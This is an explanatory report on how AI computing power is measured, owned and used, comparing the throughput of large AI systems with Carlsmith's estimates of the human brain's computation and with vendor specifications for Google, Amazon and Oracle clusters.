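# AI computing systems beyond brain-scale throughput: who runs them and what they are used for

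## How computing power is measured, owned and used

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips that do very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, which supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. These companies include frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models. They also include the hyperscalers, the five companies that own the most AI computing: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google is in both groups because it owns DeepMind.

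Outsiders have much better evidence about how much arithmetic these companies' machines can perform each second than about what the companies use them for. They can count the cooling units on a roof in a satellite photograph or add up a chip maker's sales, but neither method shows what software is running inside the building. Judging whether the machines' throughput far exceeds estimates for the human brain, and what the machines do, also depends on a few units and distinctions that are easy to get wrong by a factor of two or more.

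### Operations per second, and why one chip has several speeds

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Throughput is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second. This is the standard measure of chip performance, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an introduction by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Each prefix is a thousand times larger than the one before: a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second, a petaFLOP/s 10^15, an exaFLOP/s 10^18 and a zettaFLOP/s 10^21.

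A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s for a full day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Researchers usually give the work needed to train a model in FLOP and the capacity of a machine in FLOP/s. Product sheets write the rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to mistake for the plural of FLOP.

Throughput also depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Sixty-four bits hold about sixteen significant decimal digits, which simulations in physics and engineering often need. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, and the common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput.

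The Nvidia H100, released in 2022, shows how much the resulting ratings can differ. The table gives Nvidia's published ratings, in teraFLOP/s, for the matrix-multiplication circuits in the larger version of the chip.

| Number format | Nvidia's listed rating | Rating without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 67 | 67 |
| 32 bits (TF32, a reduced-precision format) | 989 | about 495 |
| 16 bits | 1,979 | about 990 |
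| 8 bits | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The right-hand column gives the more useful figures because Nvidia's listed ratings below 64 bits assume "sparsity", which most real work lacks. Sparsity means that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, arranged in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for researchers who use the university's chips, gives the values without sparsity as half of those listed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating data center capacity makes the same correction. Without sparsity, the H100's rating is about 0.99 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.98 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits.

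At 64 bits, the same chip performs less than a tenth of a petaFLOP/s, a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate. An AI cluster's 8-bit rating would therefore be thirty times a scientific supercomputer's 64-bit rating even if both machines had the same number of these chips.

This report uses 10^15 FLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s) as its reference figure for the human brain. That is about the rated peak of a single H100 chip at 16-bit precision.

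### The H100-equivalent

Companies use chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, converts chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit throughput without sparsity by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, or about two-thirds of an H100-equivalent.

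Going back from the unit to throughput takes one multiplication. For 100,000 H100-equivalents:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits

That is 200 exaFLOP/s. If the chips are H100s, their 16-bit throughput is half that.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. The choice matters little when comparing chips with each other, since the peak throughput of most chips rises in about the same proportion as the numbers get shorter. It matters more when comparing a chip with something else, such as a brain, because that comparison depends on the chip's absolute throughput, which doubles with a switch from 16 to 8 bits.

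H100-equivalents are a reasonable measure of how much arithmetic a company could do, but a poor measure of how many customers it could serve, because they leave out memory. Two chips with the same arithmetic rating can differ a good deal in how much data they hold and how quickly they can fetch it. Epoch AI calls its conversions approximate and considers them most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Answering users' requests often depends more on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that accounts for both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit throughput grew 2.6-fold, according to the listing in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

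### Peak and sustained throughput

Every rating so far is a peak, the most a chip can do in theory. Sustained throughput is what the chip achieves on real work, and utilisation is sustained throughput divided by peak. Sustained throughput is lower than peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips, and because large jobs stall when a component fails. At an illustrative utilisation of 40%, the 100,000 H100-equivalents above would sustain about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s instead of 2 × 10^20.

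Estimates of a company's computing power rarely correct for how much of it is used. When Epoch AI writes that a developer "used" a certain number of H100-equivalents, it means the developer had them available, though some may have been idle. Electricity consumption is not a reliable measure of use either, because a chip waiting for data still draws power. Epoch AI puts the average power draw of large AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, but a site running at 70% of its electrical capacity may be achieving a much smaller share of its peak arithmetic.

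### Chips, clusters, data centers and fleets

An H100 server commonly holds eight chips, while Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system holds 72 chips of the Blackwell generation. The product names make chip counts easy to misread. A "GB200" is a module with two Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI has found that when industry sources write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 individual chips rather than 50,000 complete systems, which would contain 3.6 million chips.

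A cluster is a group of servers joined by a network fast enough for them to share one job. A data center is a physical site, which may or may not form a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (typically within about 10 km), share a hardware owner or operator, and contain AI chips, whether or not they are networked together. A company's fleet is all the computing hardware it has across all its sites.

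A company usually has much more computing power in total than it applies to any one task. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly 15% of the company's AI computing power at the time. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s.

Fleet totals based on chip sales also include chips that are not yet running, because chip makers record a sale before anyone switches the chip on. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, though by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. The stock of chips is growing so quickly that even a short delay has a large effect on the totals. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a three-month lag would mean that about a fifth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was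 not yet running, and a six-month lag would mean two-fifths.

### Megawatts

Companies and local authorities often describe data centers by electrical power instead of throughput. One installation can have several correct power figures too, depending on which equipment is counted. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, each chip draws up to 700 watts, which makes 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and Epoch AI puts the draw of a typical H100 server at 1,275 watts per chip, or about 128 MW in all. Switches and other equipment between the servers add roughly another 14%, bringing the total to about 145 MW. This total is the IT power, the capacity needed for all the computing equipment.

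Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add to the power used by the IT equipment. The ratio of total facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at full load of 1.2 for sites run by hyperscalers such as Google or Amazon and 1.4 for other sites, which gives the example a total of between 174 and 203 MW. Annual averages are lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days; Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025.

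A figure in megawatts is ambiguous if it isn't labeled as IT power or whole-facility power. OpenAI, for example, has published its capacity in gigawatts. Epoch AI uses that disclosure to estimate the company's throughput, and gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power and 10% that it meant the whole facility.

To convert a data center's IT power into FLOP/s, an analyst has to know or guess which chips it uses, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. By Epoch AI's numbers, one megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s, or GB200 systems equivalent to about 1,200 H100s.

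### Owners and users

The owner of a chip is often not the company that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips in data centers that cloud companies own or operate. The industry prefers to call this "buying compute", which can give the impression that they own the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, while Anthropic's main suppliers were Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave joining that year. According to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centers, while younger companies have to rely on others.

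*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The prospectus also sets out plans for data centers of the company's own, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), though partners would still provide the land, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity, according to *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026).

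Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies, which also need those chips for other things. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, relies mainly on the Colossus data centers that its parent company, SpaceX, owns near Memphis, Tennessee. Since May 2026, however, Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, has rented the whole of the first Colossus site.

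*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It cautioned that a system's location does not establish who uses it, since many systems are available remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI adds that the contract between a building's owner and the AI company using it is often secret.

Some computing has no single obvious user. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI cannot redirect those chips to research. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total, but it includes the comparable capacity in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch AI estimates that such decisions change the totals by around 10–25%.

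### What the computing is for

Most of the work falls into five categories. In experiments, developers train models at various scales to test ideas, generate artificial training data and build models that they never release. The final training run produces the released model. Denain and Wu, who studied AI companies' research spending, describe this run as only the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration. Serving means running a finished model to answer requests from users and customers, and is the main commercial form of what engineers call inference. Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or advertisements a person sees, and probably take a large share of the chips at Google and Meta. Cloud companies also rent capacity to other firms.

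Rental overlaps with other uses of computing power. If Google rents chips to Anthropic, the capacity is rental for Google and research or serving for Anthropic, and a total that included both would count it twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the hyperscalers' use of their computing into cloud rental, internal AI laboratories, and products such as search and advertising, and says that even their order by size is unclear.

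The same rack of chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides what share goes to training, research and serving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). An inspector with a complete list of the chips in a building would still need the company's records to find out what they had been used for.

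## Estimates of the human brain's throughput

The reference figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts in neuroscience and other fields and compared four estimation methods. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does, and gave a probability of less than 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

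Both judgments assume that the right software exists, and Carlsmith says it may be very hard to create. Developers now create AI software mostly by training models, which takes far more computing than running them. ResNet-152, an image classifier he cites, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. A computer could have enough throughput to run a program as capable as a brain long before anyone could create that program.

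The four methods give very different results, and two of them give different results depending on how one applies them.

| Method | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Modeling the signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina, using Hans Moravec's estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina, using neural-network models | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
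| Physical limits on energy | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication capacity, compared with one chip | at most 10^14 |
| Communication capacity, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith describes these estimates as back-of-the-envelope calculations. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he thinks the way he found his experts may have biased the sample toward people who favor low figures.

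### What the number means

Carlsmith sought to estimate how many FLOP/s would let a computer perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He defines a task as turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. He leaves aside whether the computer would also be conscious.

He explains the limits of this approach with an analogy. Suppose a builder wants to know how many bricks a bridge needs, and the only bridge nearby is made of steel. The builder could work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel, and that number would be enough. But a cleverer design might need far fewer, and no single number of bricks "equals" the steel bridge. Similarly, a brain estimate gives a computing budget that should suffice, but it is neither the minimum nor a measurement of something the brain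 does.

### Counting signals between neurons

In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith says he puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's cells. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, which communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a fiber to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There it usually triggers the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. If that voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

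A great deal more goes on inside each cell. Carlsmith's reason for ignoring most of it is that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends out. A model that reproduces the signals can therefore skip the rest. Most of the cost should then come from the synapses, and the estimate is a product of three numbers:

synapses × spikes per second arriving at each × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

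| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** | **10,000** |

Half of the spread in the estimates (on a logarithmic scale) comes from two facts about the brain that neuroscientists have not determined precisely. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Most estimates of their number fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron.

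The average firing rate is uncertain too. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but firing takes energy, and the brain's supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire on average about 0.16 times a second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, though electrodes may be more likely to detect the most active cells. Carlsmith considers an average of 10 spikes a second possible but unlikely. That rate would raise the top of the range to 10^18.

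The other half of the spread comes from the number of operations needed to model one spike. In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, which takes one addition. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated behavior. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, estimated 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, citing estimates that a synapse stores around five bits or less. Chips' 8-bit ratings are therefore a reasonable match for this part of the estimate.

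Many earlier estimates use the same multiplication. Nick Bostrom got about 10^17 operations per second in 1998 by assuming 100 spikes a second, and Max Tegmark got 10^15 in 2017 by assuming one spike a second. Carlsmith found that most of the disagreement in this literature comes from different assumptions about synapse counts and firing rates. Agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because if the method is wrong, they are all wrong.

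### What else a model of the brain would have to compute

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This may add substantially to the total, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Carlsmith's budget counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while many neuron models update every cell a thousand times a second or more. The total depends on how complicated the neuron model is.

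| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron, 13 FLOP per millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the cell's electrical currents, 120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond | 10^17 |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate one detailed neuron model | 10^21 |

Carlsmith uses the first and third rows as his limits, so his range for firing is the same as for the synapses. He thinks the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than needed to match the brain's performance, and has the impression that many computational neuroscientists with a view on this would agree.

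Nobody knows exactly how learning changes synapses, so Carlsmith considered how much computation the known candidate mechanisms would require. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to recent activity need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training AI models, takes about twice as much computation as running a network without learning. Either fits within the allowance of 100 FLOP per spike, although Carlsmith regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

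He expects the brain's other signals to add little to the estimate. Some chemical messengers drift slowly between cells and affect whole groups at once, so a model would not have to track them at each synapse. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and probably help process information. But one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be odd if glia did most of the processing.

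Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike reaches it, an assumption that could shift the whole range. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, this requires between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s before adding any further detail. Carlsmith sees the extra work as an engineering inefficiency that better hardware or software could avoid. If he is wrong, his estimate is too low by a few orders of magnitude.

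### Could one neuron need a deep network?

An experiment that David Beniaguev and colleagues described in 2020 supports a higher figure. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculated that such a network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and that running one for every neuron in the brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

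Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to incoming signals in a complicated way. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

Carlsmith gives the result some weight, but not much. Beniaguev's team expected that a more thorough search might find a smaller network that does the same job. Their network also had to match the neuron's voltage and the timing of individual spikes very closely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. More generally, the network's size may not measure the neuron's ability, because simulating a system can take more computation than the system itself can perform. Predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. To avoid this problem, the team proposed teaching a living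 neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figure.

The wider issue is how to model dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce spikes themselves, but simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. One set of measurements in live animals found 5 to 10 times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

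Carlsmith's reply to this draws on Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of Anthropic, whose arguments had prompted the investigation. Amodei pointed out that dendrites form a tree. A tree can have no more branching points than inputs, which limits the number of extra operations. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and deciding whether to fire takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs first, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the increase is at most about elevenfold.

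This works only if the simple model already processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's estimate includes compute only for inputs that carry a spike, and a model that had to recompute 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond could need 100 or 1,000 times as much compute. He acknowledges this, and calls dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed to model firing.

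### Reasons the figure could be too high

Counting parts can also overstate how much a machine computes. Carlsmith gives the example of the Nvidia V100, a chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less. Counting synapses may overstate the brain's computation in the same way.

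Some direct evidence of redundancy in the brain comes from local networks of thousands of neurons, where researchers have found that activity follows only about ten independent variables. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. A computer has almost no such noise and could store that quantity once. Evolution was also limited to slow cells and about 20 watts of power, and it could not restart the design from scratch.

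None of this shows how much lower the figure should be. The V100 example could also support a higher figure, since someone who does not know how a system works can choose a model that is too simple to work at all. Carlsmith still finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, but concedes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

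### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the computing power required in proportion to the size of the whole brain. It doesn't work from individual cells and synapses. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a popular choice because scientists know its input (light) and can record its output (spikes in the optic nerve).

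Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988. He treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and he assumed ten detections per second for each:

10^6 fibers × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gave him 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith also scales the retina estimate by the number of neurons, the number of synapses and energy use, and gets results between 10^12 and 10^15. The main objection is that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to a very wide range of light levels.

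More recent models match the retina's actual output much more closely, but they need far more compute. Carlsmith used two neural networks trained to predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain, one from salamander recordings and the other from primate recordings. Estimates based on them are 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina, and between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He treated this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large, and he was unsure how much more computation they would need to model a million cells instead of a handful. He was also surprised that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the computation required by 10,000 or more.

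Carlsmith compared the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes see, with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier. The classifier takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognize roughly ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then adjusted this figure for the classifier's shortcomings, since it processes smaller images than people do, distinguishes fewer categories and makes mistakes that people would not, and for the share of the brain that does comparable work.

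In his middle case, Carlsmith multiplies the classifier's compute by 100 and assumes that this accounts for 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other inputs give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He says he made up both the multiplier and the percentage, and he doubts that the percentage is well defined, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning.

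### Limits from energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many bits it can erase per second. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. On 20 watts, an ideal computer could do about 10^21 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The multiplying circuits that engineers build erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 operations per second.

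The principle alone doesn't rule out that reproducing the brain's work would take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, because the brain need not work by FLOPs. In theory, a machine can also perform any computation while erasing almost nothing, by keeping enough information to run each step backward.

Carlsmith finds the argument persuasive because the brain's known mechanisms are far from that efficient. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it relies on chemicals diffusing from place to place, which cannot be reversed without using energy. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, made the point in terms of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs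 at least ten to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Such arguments are the main reason Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than 10^21 FLOP/s, though some of the experts he interviewed did not accept them.

### Communication capacity

A computer has to move information as well as calculate with it. If brains and computers strike a similar balance between the two, the brain's throughput could be roughly estimated from its communication capacity. Carlsmith reports two attempts to do this but did not check either in detail.

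Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across longer distances, compared with about 10^12 within a V100 chip and 3 × 10^11 between chips. Since the chip moves data faster in both cases, it may also calculate faster, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. But if each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

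The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's throughput using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine can search a large random network by following the links between points. AI Impacts treated each neuron as a point and each synapse as a link, so that a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link. This gave a range of about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

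AI Impacts and Carlsmith both start from the number of spikes crossing synapses, and their counts are similar. AI Impacts gets a higher result almost entirely because it allows 500 to 600 FLOP per crossing, while Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100. Carlsmith based his range on models of what a synapse does, whereas AI Impacts used a ratio that reflects how engineers happened to balance a few supercomputers. Christiano observed that this balance has changed over time.

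### Is FLOP/s the wrong unit for a brain?

Carlsmith estimates the FLOPs a computer would need to do the same tasks as the brain, so his figures do not depend on the brain using floating-point arithmetic. He agrees that it does not, which is a common objection to all these figures. The brain and a computer can need very different numbers of operations for a particular task. A chip multiplies two 32-bit numbers in one FLOP, while a person doing it in their head uses a vast number of spikes.

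The more serious objection is that a computer also needs memory and fast connections. Carlsmith assumes it has enough of both that neither slows the arithmetic, and he says arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modeling. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-scale network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the network's wiring at every step.

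If Carlsmith is right, a machine rated above 10^15 FLOP/s meets one requirement for matching a brain, but it may fail others. Anders Sandberg, who has studied brain emulation, and others have separately estimated the brain's memory, and a full comparison would need those estimates too.

### Simulating a brain

Building a working copy of the brain is a different goal from matching its performance, and the computing power it takes depends on how faithful the copy has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of whole brain emulation describes several levels of fidelity. The table gives some of these levels, as reported by Carlsmith.

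| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| The chemistry of the cell's metabolism | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 |

Respondents to an informal poll at a workshop on the subject placed the necessary level of detail between individual spikes and metabolism, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such workshops are not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

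*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator on the LineShine supercomputer at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the range for a human brain. Modeling each neuron in more detail reduces the number that the same hardware can simulate. *CerebroSim* cites a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulated neurons were biophysical models, which represent the cell's electrical behavior in detail, but there were only about a ten-thousandth as many of them as in a human brain. An earlier project on another Japanese machine, the K computer, simulated a network the size of the human cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, according to the references in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025).

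The number of synapses a machine can simulate depends mostly on its memory. It is a poor measure of throughput because a simulation can run slowly. A program that takes ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity needs only a tenth of the FLOP/s it would need to run in real time. Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who simulated large networks at IBM, estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

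Researchers measure this speed with the real-time factor, the time a simulation takes divided by the time it simulates, so a lower factor is faster. *Constructive community race* (2025) reviews results from a standard network that many groups have used to compare their software and hardware. In one result from 2021, the simulator NeuronGPU ran faster on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, than on a V100, a data-center card. The V100 has higher peak FLOP/s, so peak FLOP/s evidently did not determine the speed.

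Simulating a system can take much more computation than matching its performance, because a simulation reproduces the system's internal workings as well as its results. Hobbyists have simulated the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million cycles per second. The simulation ran at a thousand cycles per second, on a computer running at about a billion. Carlsmith estimates that the simulation was about a million times less efficient than the chip, though it produced only the same outputs. If the brain resembles the 6502 in this respect, a program designed only to do the brain's tasks could need far less computation than a simulation of the brain.

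A simulation can also be large and fast without doing anything a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, since the network is so small. The map shows which neurons connect, but researchers still did not know enough about how each cell responds to its inputs.

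## Company specifications, benchmarks and published training runs

Google and Oracle advertise AI systems with peak speeds from 42.5 exaFLOP/s to 16 zettaFLOP/s. Each figure is a chip's rated speed multiplied by a number of chips, and the larger figures describe systems that a company could build but may not have built. Measurements are scarcer and cover smaller machines. Two public benchmarks time standard tasks on working hardware, and a few developers have published enough about a training run to show how fast their chips ran.

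### What companies say about their largest systems

The fifth column of this table converts each system to its peak at 8 bits without sparsity.

| System | Chips | Company's figure | Number format | Peak at 8 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 42.5 exaFLOP/s | 8 bits | 42.5 exaFLOP/s | Running |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 121 exaFLOP/s | 4 bits | about 60 exaFLOP/s | Announced April 2026 |
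| Google TPU 8t chips on one network | 134,000 | 1.7 zettaFLOP/s | 4 bits | about 0.85 zettaFLOP/s | Design maximum |
| Amazon Project Rainier | nearly 500,000 | none | – | about 0.65 zettaFLOP/s | Running |
| Amazon Trainium3 cluster | up to 1 million | none | – | about 2.5 zettaFLOP/s | Design maximum |
| Oracle Zettascale10 | up to 800,000 | up to 16 zettaFLOP/s | apparently 4 bits with sparsity | about 4 zettaFLOP/s | Maximum offered |

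Google groups its AI chips, called TPUs, into pods that share a fast internal network. Google's *Ironwood* announcement gives the Ironwood chip (the TPUv7) a peak of 4.6 petaFLOP/s, and a chart in insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025) shows that this figure is for 8-bit operations. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* advertises nearly three times the computing performance per pod for the next generation, but most of that gain comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, rate the new chip at 12.6 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, which gives the advertised 121 exaFLOP/s for a pod of 9,600 chips. They also say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix circuits. At 8 bits the new pod would therefore perform about 60 exaFLOP/s, or 1.4 times as much as the old one.

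Amazon's Project Rainier is the largest system in the table that a company has described as finished. In late 2025 Amazon said that it was fully operational, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips in several US data centers, and that Anthropic was using it to build and run its Claude models. Amazon published no total in FLOP/s, but Epoch AI's rating of 1,299 teraFLOP/s per chip gives about 650 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits. Amazon said the system has more than five times the computing power Anthropic used to train its previous models, but did not say how much that was. It also referred to tens of thousands of 64-chip servers, although half a million chips would fill fewer than 8,000.

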